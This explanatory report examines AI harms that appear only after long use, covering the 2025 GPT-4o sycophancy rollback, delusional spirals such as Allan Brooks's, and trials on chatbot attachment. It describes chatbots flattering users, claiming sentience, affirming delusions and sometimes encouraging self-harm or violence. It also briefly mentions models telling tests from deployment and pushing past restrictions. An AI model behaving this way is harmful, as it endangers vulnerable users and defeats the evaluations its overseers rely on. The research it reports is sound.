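# AI failures that take months of real-world use to surface

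## Which AI failures take months to appear, and why does the delay matter?

Before releasing a new model, AI companies score its answers to fixed sets of questions, have staff hold conversations with it, and let a small share of users try it. These tests are good at finding faults that show up in a single answer or a short session, but much worse at finding harms that build up over weeks, months or years. For example, a user may talk himself into a false belief with a chatbot's help, a worker may lose a skill after handing it to software, or an automated assistant's stored notes may slowly fill with mistakes. The delay matters because developers correct their systems mostly by watching what goes wrong in use. A harm that surfaces late can reach many people, and outlast the version that caused it, before anyone changes anything.

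### The GPT-4o rollback and the harm it left behind

In the spring of 2025, one problem with ChatGPT was discovered quickly and another slowly. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then answered most users by default. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy. Vocal users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" as a business, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates and an unusually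 frank account of why nobody stopped the launch.

The automated tests had generally looked good, and so had the A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the positive test results. It tentatively attributed the fault to several changes made together, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time. This problem isn't limited to the April update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to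 come back daily. A user who was becoming unhealthily dependent would also have raised both measures.

The slower story had already begun. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The rollback did not deal with this, because the version it restored dated from late March and Altman's own public complaint about "sycophant-y" updates covered that version too. In May, with the restored model in place, a Manhattan accountant named Eugene Torres asked ChatGPT about the idea that reality is a simulation, and lost his grip on what was real; The Star carried his story in *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) in June. Wide attention came later in the summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's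 *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), from late August, describes such reports as having gone viral in recent weeks. By November Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. (A journalists' count of cases is not a rate, and it cannot establish what caused each crisis.)

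OpenAI caught the April flattery in about three days, and anyone could see it by typing one silly question. The harm that flattery may have contributed to took months to become a public concern.

### Iterative deployment and what it takes for granted

OpenAI treats learning from use as its main method rather than a fallback for when tests fail. Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, it releases systems in steps and uses what goes wrong to correct the next one. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for releasing weaker versions first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations, and for a "tight feedback loop" of learning and correction. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at nearly all intellectual work) to arrive in a single jump. On that view, it made sense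 to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

Limited, monitored use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. While a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions, and then restored access. Several weeks later, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

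That success depended on the failures showing up while few people had access. Iterative deployment assumes that a fault becomes visible before it has done much damage and before the next system arrives, and that the developer can tell which system caused it. Slow harms strain all three assumptions. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year to May 2025, about one every ten weeks. Someone harmed by six months of steady use in that period would have talked to three or four versions, and the one that started the harm might have been retired by the time the harm was clear. Lessons from a retired version still have some value, though OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Faster research speeds up the developer's part of this cycle, but it doesn't shorten the months of use before a harm appears.

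Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company's account tips it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. A harm that takes months to appear cannot meet that standard on launch day. The same OpenAI document does say that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and it allows for restricted releases to trusted users. But the company can act early only if somebody has thought of the harm and has the authority to delay a launch over it. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance when it shipped the April update, but had not yet made that work part of its launch checks. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there and had raised concerns about companion chatbots years before, told the Times that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

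Governments face the same difficulty. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities advance quickly but evidence about risks emerges slowly, so policymakers can do damage either by adopting a poor remedy too soon or by waiting for proof.

### Why a fault surfaces late

AI failures can take months to find for four main reasons, and more than one may apply to a given harm.

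The fault may be rare, so that it takes a large volume of use to produce a single case. After August 2025 OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to some 560,000 people. At that rate a trial with 1,000 users would contain 0.7 such people on average, and about half of all such trials would contain none. It would take around 4,300 users to have a 95% chance of including even one. (The estimate counts people showing signs, whatever the cause.)

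The fault may also build up in one person or one system. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period might eventually give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. Short test conversations would miss this, however many were run, because none would last long enough for the fault to appear. Delusional spirals, in which a chatbot affirms a user's false beliefs and they grow stronger, seem to build up in the same way, judging by the 19 transcripts that researchers studied for Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026).

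Some harms appear only across a population. Suppose a chatbot helps every job applicant in a city write a better cover letter. Each applicant is pleased, and someone who read every conversation would find nothing wrong. But employers receive thousands of polished letters so similar that they no longer help in choosing between applicants. OpenAI's list of possible failures includes a category of this sort, "societal disruption", which covers growing inequality and shifts in a society's values and norms.

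Finally, a fault may be present from the start but stay hidden until something triggers it or creates an opportunity for it. An automated agent that pays a firm's invoices might have been liable to pay a forged one from its first day, but the firm will learn this only when someone sends a forgery, perhaps in the eighth month. Long runs make such an encounter more likely. OpenAI's long-running model often kept trying where earlier models had stopped at a restriction, which gave it more chances to find a weakness. Tests may also fail to create the conditions that expose a fault. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

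### Three parts of the delay

Whatever the reason, the wait between release and a settled finding has three parts. Development time, or latency, runs from the start of exposure to the first point at which an attentive observer could have seen the harm. Noticing time runs from that point until somebody does see it. Then comes the time it takes to establish that the AI system was the cause. (Epidemiologists use similar words a little differently: in *Planning and Conducting Clinical Research*, the "latent period" is the time during which a disease is present but not yet manifest.)

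In a hypothetical case, a company releases a companion chatbot that sends friendly messages late at night, and 100,000 people start using it on the same day. Some begin to sleep badly, and by week 10 a doctor could diagnose the first cases of insomnia, but nobody asks these users about their sleep. In week 24 an employee notices how many support emails mention tiredness. The company suspects the chatbot but can't prove it, because insomnia is common. Within half a year, 2,600 users develop it, but 2,000 would have done so anyway (the background rate). The company can't tell from an email whether its writer is one of the extra 600. Lonely people who already sleep poorly may also be the most likely to want a chatbot at midnight. To find out whether the night messages cause insomnia, the company switches them off for a random half of a new group of users. The harm takes 10 weeks to develop again,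 and it takes 6 more for enough cases to gather, so the company gets its answer in week 40.

| Weeks spent on each part | As it happened | Sleep question every week from launch | Weekly question and random comparison group from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm develops | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Someone notices | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Cause established | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 16 |

Asking users a question each week removes most of the time it takes to notice the problem but doesn't shorten the other stages. Setting up the comparison group on launch day saves another 12 weeks, because an experiment that starts after the alarm has to wait for the problem to develop again. No arrangement in the table shortens the first 10 weeks. If the company updates its chatbot every 10 weeks, as OpenAI roughly did, then in the original case it gets its answer about a version it replaced 30 weeks earlier.

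In medicine, harms can take years to be reported and years more to be acted on. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) traced drugs withdrawn from sale over about six decades. The median time was 8 years from launch to the first published report of the adverse reaction, 6 years from that report to the first withdrawal, and 18 years from launch to withdrawal (the distributions are skewed, so the medians do not add up). For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4, 3 and 10 years. Reports came sooner for newer drugs, but quicker reports did not bring correspondingly quicker withdrawals. The comparison with AI is loose, because the first interval includes both the time a harm took to develop and the time people took to notice it, the second includes both proving the cause and regulators' deliberations,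 and the data omit harms that no one traced to a drug. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that better detection alone will speed up everything after it.

People often confuse failures that develop slowly with failures that are found late. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years, for questions about weight loss or whether his dog could eat shepherd's pie, before a conversation about pi in May 2025 led him into a delusion about a new kind of mathematics (Michigan Public, 2026). The trouble started with that conversation and escalated soon afterwards, so the earlier years of use don't count as time the harm took to develop. The gap between the March emails and the August headlines doesn't measure how slowly the harm grew either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe effects that lasted a few hours in some users and weeks or months in others.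 During that period, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress. Much of the delay came from not noticing the harm, and a search could have shortened it. A harm that does need two years to develop can be found the week it becomes visible if somebody is measuring on a schedule, but more monitoring would not make it visible any sooner.

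OpenAI has since announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges over time, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Establishing the cause has taken longer. Fifteen months after the emails to Altman, *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) could only propose a mechanism, in which a chatbot's mirroring of the user's language, personalised content and sycophancy may combine to strengthen a delusion. Clinicians told the Times that the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those already prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5% to 15% of the population. This makes the cause harder to establish because, without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of them would have fallen ill anyway.

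## How do delusional beliefs build up in long chatbot use?

The most detailed evidence on delusional spirals comes from people who went through one and then handed over their chat histories. AI companies rarely share such conversations, so for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Mehta and colleagues collected them directly from 19 users who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. These logs, together with interviews, one very well documented case and some mathematical modelling, give a fairly clear picture of how a spiral might work. They provide much less evidence about how often spirals happen or whether the chatbot was the cause.

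### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a message may do, such as express suicidal thoughts (for a user) or claim to have feelings (for a chatbot). They then had a language model read every message, along with the three before it, and score how well each code fitted. To check the scores, team members labelled 560 messages by hand. The model agreed moderately with the human majority, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613 on a related measure.

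By Moore and colleagues' count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. In the final version of the study, from the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, they report some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages.

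Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, but long conversations also leave more time for romance, and the logs aren't enough to separate the two effects.

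The chatbots handled crises unevenly. Two of the researchers read and confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts a third of the time.

The true rates may well be lower than these percentages, because on 280 randomly chosen messages the model applied a code 49 times and the human majority applied one 25 times. One user's history accounts for 121,415 of the messages, nearly a third of the total, so that person strongly affects any rate taken over all messages. Nobody ran the same inventory on the logs of people who came to no harm. Chatbots restated what the user had just said in 36.3% of their messages, but they may do that just as often when helping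 someone plan a holiday.

The 19 users were also not a random sample. They came through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Singh's *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI raised this objection when the study first appeared. The company said that the researchers had studied a small group selected for reported harm, and that the results did not reflect typical use or its newest models. This means the study can't be used to estimate how common spirals are. The selection matters less for the finding that chatbots flattered deluded users and sometimes encouraged violence, since those replies are in the logs however the users were chosen. Most of the conversations were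 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Logs from its successor, GPT-5, also contained sycophancy and delusions, but there were too few to compare the two models.

### From a question about pi to a call to the authorities

Interviews cover what the logs leave out, such as how people behaved away from the screen. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine members of an online community for people who had been through a spiral, speaking with each for 60 to 90 minutes. The study is still running and had fifteen participants by April 2026. Many of the nine had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense joint projects. Some came to believe that the chatbot was alive. They described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships, and some dismissed their families' worries. Because they already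 saw the experience as a delusion when interviewed, they may have described a neater progression than the one they lived through.

New York Times reporters analysed the exported chat history of Allan Brooks, the Toronto-area recruiter who came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. DT Next reprinted their account as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

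His case shows most of the steps in the mechanism that researchers and clinicians have proposed. In their account, a chatbot affirms an unusual idea and the user becomes more convinced of it. The user then pulls away from people who doubt the idea and spends more time with the chatbot, whose safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer.

ChatGPT began affirming Brooks's ideas on the first night, 6 May 2025. When he remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers that reply the turning point. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that within 36 messages of his first question about pi, ChatGPT was telling him that he had "pierced the veil".

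Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time and his conviction grew. When he wanted proof, it claimed to have run simulations in which his theory broke the encryption that protects global payments. He was obsessed within 48 hours, and on 15 May, nine days in, he was warning the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

Brooks then began to hide his beliefs from people who might have challenged them. His older brother told him to snap out of it, and Brooks told ChatGPT that he was now playing the matter down. "You don't need him to believe you," it replied. But the friends he sent screenshots to were excited, and some of them were drawn into the delusion too.

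By the second week Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, eating little and sleeping badly. It is hard to tell whether this was a cause or a symptom. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, including the long hours without enough food or sleep. She also thought his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Even with a complete transcript, professionals disagreed about whether he had been ill, and the transcript can't show how those three weeks would have gone without a chatbot.

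### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether only gullible people can be talked into a delusion this way. They used a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly, an "ideal Bayesian" who changes her beliefs by exactly as much as each piece of evidence warrants.

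Suppose a user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous, when in fact they are safe. In each round of conversation she voices an opinion at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 60% sure they are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts and reports one to her. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way, as a news story about a rare allergic reaction might. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever supports what she has just said. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial.

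A fact suggesting danger would turn up with probability 3/5 if vaccines were dangerous and 2/5 if they were safe, so each such report multiplies her odds in favour of danger by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. If she starts at even odds, one report raises her belief that vaccines are dangerous to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12, she is more than 99% sure, the point at which Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic.

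With an impartial chatbot this rarely happens, because only 40% of its reports point the wrong way. A chatbot that always flatters but never lies can choose which of two facts to report. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her whenever at least one of the facts points that way, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. If she says that they are safe, it reports danger only when both facts point to danger, which happens 16% of the time. As she leans further towards the false belief, she voices it more often and so hears it confirmed more often.

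| Net reports of danger so far | Her confidence in the false belief | Chance that the next report supports it: impartial chatbot | Chance that the next report supports it: truthful flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 53% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 64% |

While a user is less than about 71% confident in a false belief, the conversation still tends to bring her back to the truth. Above that level, each reply is more likely than not to push her further away. A few unlucky reports early on can carry her past that point, and the chatbot's selection of facts then tends to strengthen the false belief, even though every fact she has heard is true.

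Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent facts, catastrophic spirals became more common as sycophancy rose, and half of the simulated users spiralled when the chatbot always flattered them. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals less common but did not prevent them. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage than a flattering one, which suggests that the feedback loop between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies contributes to spirals beyond the effect of false facts alone.

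Warning the user also helped, but again only in part. The researchers modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and tries to work out how much. She spiralled far less often, but still more than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. When the share was higher, she could detect the flattery. Brooks had noticed it too, and at one point asked ChatGPT whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become. It admitted that it had, but he carried on for another week.

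The model shows that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or bad faith, but it can't be used to estimate how many real people will have one. It also assumes that the user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot. If she also hears one randomly chosen fact from someone else in every round, and the other numbers stay the same, the confidence at which the conversation starts to work against her rises from about 71% to about 92%. This suggests that withdrawing from other people could be so damaging because a user who stops talking to sceptics loses the evidence that would have offset the flattery.

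The model measures time in exchanges. Brooks had more than 5,000 in three weeks, roughly 240 a day, so he would have completed the model's 100 rounds in less than a day. Someone who had five exchanges a week would need 20 weeks. Real beliefs won't follow the formula so neatly, and the occasional user hears from many more people between messages, but the calculation gives one reason why two people using the same chatbot could develop delusional beliefs at very different speeds.

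### Why the chatbot does not pull out of the spiral

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the same 19 people's messages, suggests that a chatbot may continue a delusional theme after the user drops it, which flattery alone would not explain. The paper estimates how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones through four routes, which run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party's earlier messages to its own later ones. A version of the model without the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much worse.

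Mehta and colleagues found that a user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved within about half a chatbot turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and faded more slowly. The chatbot's own earlier messages influenced it most. Their effect took about two and a half turns to halve, and on average they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Users' own earlier messages raised the equivalent odds for users by only about half. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has stopped.

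Their method relies on the order of events. If the chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's next ones, beyond what the user's own history predicts, the chatbot may be influencing the user. But something outside the conversation could produce the same pattern. A person entering a manic episode, for example, might write more and more delusional messages while the chatbot just follows along. The researchers acknowledge that only an experiment could settle the matter, and that inducing delusions to run one would be unethical.

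OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages about a world-changing discovery, a suggestion to get some sleep and call a friend would not fit the conversation. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to the scene. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced earlier that year, may make the problem worse by carrying old material into new chats.

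DT Next recounts how the Times reporters tested whether other companies' chatbots would have done better. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation and asked each for the next reply. Whichever part of the conversation they were given, both models responded much as ChatGPT had, affirming his supposed breakthroughs while encouraging him to eat. Yet Gemini also helped to end the delusion. On 24 May, Brooks described his theory to it in a new chat as a neutral hypothetical, and it put the chance that the theory was true close to zero. The wording probably mattered as much as the new chat, because when he had asked Gemini more leading questions earlier, it replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable.

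The Times story about Brooks helped at least one other user. WAER (2026) describes a man named James who was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the story and recognised himself a few paragraphs in.

### Weeks or months?

Brooks was obsessed within two days and acting on his beliefs within nine. Within weeks of starting to talk to the chatbot, Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, according to Chandra and colleagues. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbots' safety for mental health, reports that clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis "over days or weeks". On this evidence, delusions take weeks rather than months to appear, and sometimes only days in very heavy users.

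Eleven of the chat histories that Moore and colleagues collected are dated and cover longer periods, from 346 to 1,006 days. These periods run from the first saved message to the last, so they include ordinary use unrelated to the delusion.

Some delusions may still develop more slowly, in cases that these sources miss. A sudden break with reality is easy to date and makes a striking story. Someone whose odd belief grew stronger over eighteen months might not know when it began, and might never join a support group, because joining requires deciding that the belief was false. The available cases therefore probably overrepresent fast onset.

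Clinical records avoid some of this bias, since patients don't have to volunteer for a study of chatbot harm. Moore and colleagues report that Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched Danish psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role in their mental health. But everyone in these records is already a psychiatric patient, so it is hard to tell whether a chatbot started a delusion or reinforced an existing one. The count also doesn't show how long patients had used a chatbot before their symptoms began.

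Individual case reports have similar gaps. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published reports, describes the chatbot exposure in one entry as repeated and prolonged use, "not systematically quantified". *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on psychiatric patients' use of chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive term for symptoms that appeared or worsened during chatbot use, and that the evidence so far cannot establish that the chatbot caused them.

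Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. The report on the patient with substance-induced psychosis recommends that clinicians ask which chatbots a patient uses, how often and for what purpose. If clinicians also recorded when the heavy use began and when the belief first appeared, a few hundred records would give a much better estimate of time to onset than the few dated cases now available.

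## How do attachment and well-being change over weeks and months of use?

Researchers can study attachment, unlike delusions, by experiment. They ask volunteers to talk to a chatbot every day for a month and measure how attached and how lonely they become. The evidence therefore includes randomised trials, which randomly assign each person a chatbot, as well as correlational studies, which follow people who chose how much to use one.

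On average, the trials have found small effects. Over three to six weeks, a chatbot's appeal can fade while users grow more attached to it, and most measures of well-being barely change. Only correlational studies have lasted as long as a year.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly and personal a chatbot was and measured people's reactions over four weeks. They recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK census, and each talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. A third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year.

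Participants all talked to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The team found a pattern in this activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings, confiding in the user and showing a personal interest. Adding this pattern (a "steering vector") while the model writes makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder and more formal. The researchers used five settings from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. The setting is harder for users to override with their own requests than a written instruction to be friendly.

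The trial randomly assigned each person a setting, a topic (personal matters or UK government policy), and a chatbot that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. Access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference. A second trial gave 1,506 people from the same pool a single conversation and questioned them again a month later. People were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

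Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether "liking" and "wanting" would diverge. In the psychology of addiction, liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone may keep opening a phone game every evening long after it stopped being fun. To measure liking, they asked people after every conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was from 0 to 100. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. At the end of the month, they also asked whether people wanted AI companionship in future.

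In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so about half of the change came from people tiring of warmth and half from people coming to like a businesslike chatbot. People rated both kinds equally helpful, and those ratings stayed stable all month, so it is unlikely that people had just grown bored with the study.

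Wanting, measured by separation distress, moved the other way, rising by about 2 points a week in every group. But most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may reflect a reaction to the ending more than a steady build-up. Separation distress was on average 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose slightly faster, though the difference in rate only just reached statistical significance. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with friendship, where the novelty also wears off but the sense of being understood usually grows.

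The clearest sign of wanting was that people who had used a warm chatbot for a month were about 6 points keener on future AI companionship than people who had used a cold one. Among people who had only one conversation, the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference a month later. Warm chatbots also raised belief that AI systems are really conscious by about 5 points after a month of use but not after a single conversation, so a one-session test would have missed both effects.

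This attachment brought no measurable benefit to psychosocial health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and one for social health (loneliness and social connection). Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, to within about 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average). The small difference in social health was not statistically significant. Warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

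Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so the team also classified each person by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot had risen or fallen. About 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. However, the classification is based on two trend lines per person over four weeks and is not a clinical diagnosis.

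### What the first session gets wrong

Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of single exchanges, collected when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour later. In their data, the engagement advantage of relationship-seeking chatbots was nearly three times as large in the first session as it was four weeks later.

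Early ratings overstated the lead of the warm versions, but the warm versions were still ahead on the last day. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold versions would have caught up in the seventh week, but the trial stopped in the fourth, and the gap might have settled at 3 or 4 points instead. Early ratings also don't measure how much people want AI companionship. A company that compared two versions of a chatbot for a few days would see that people preferred the warmer one, but not that this preference was fading or that the warmer one was making people want AI companionship more without improving their health.

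Daily return visits counted in favour of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. They are closer to a measure of how much people want to use a model than of how much they like using it, so they could rise while people's enjoyment fell.

Reactions were strongest at a setting of +0.5, and the warmest chatbot put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models had been getting warmer, with the typical 2025 model scoring about +0.3. That is near the level that produced the most attachment in the trial. However, the trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and people may react differently to a more capable model.

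### Heavy use, light use and no use

Apart from the loose comparison with the single-conversation group, Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots only with one another, so their trial provides little evidence on whether a month of talking to any chatbot is better or worse than a month without one. A joint trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI has the same limitation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (free choice, a personal question or an impersonal one). People ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Since everyone used a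 chatbot, the researchers could not rule out the season or the holidays as the cause of these changes.

Participants who talked longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more compulsive in their use, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. Because participants chose how long to talk, this finding is correlational. For example, a person going through a divorce in week two might well become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

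In the randomised part of the trial, at the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were a little less lonely and less dependent than people with a text chatbot, but the advantage faded among heavier users. This comparison is imperfect because the expressive voice led people to talk for about six minutes a day, compared with four for text, so adjusting for time spent also removes part of the voice's effect.

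Participants in these trials used ChatGPT very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month. Allan Brooks spent about 14 hours a day on it during his delusional spiral. More ordinary use can also far exceed the trial average. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median participant spent 39 hours in four weeks on Ash, a mental health chatbot, though some of that may be time when the app was open and idle. OpenAI can observe heavy use directly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) tracked how about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode changed their usage over three months, but usage figures alone can't show whether a person is getting lonelier.

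In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

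Only 155 people finished the trial, about 78 in each group. A simple comparison of groups that size will usually detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but it will miss a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation about nine times in ten. A large average effect over three weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

### What happens when people stop

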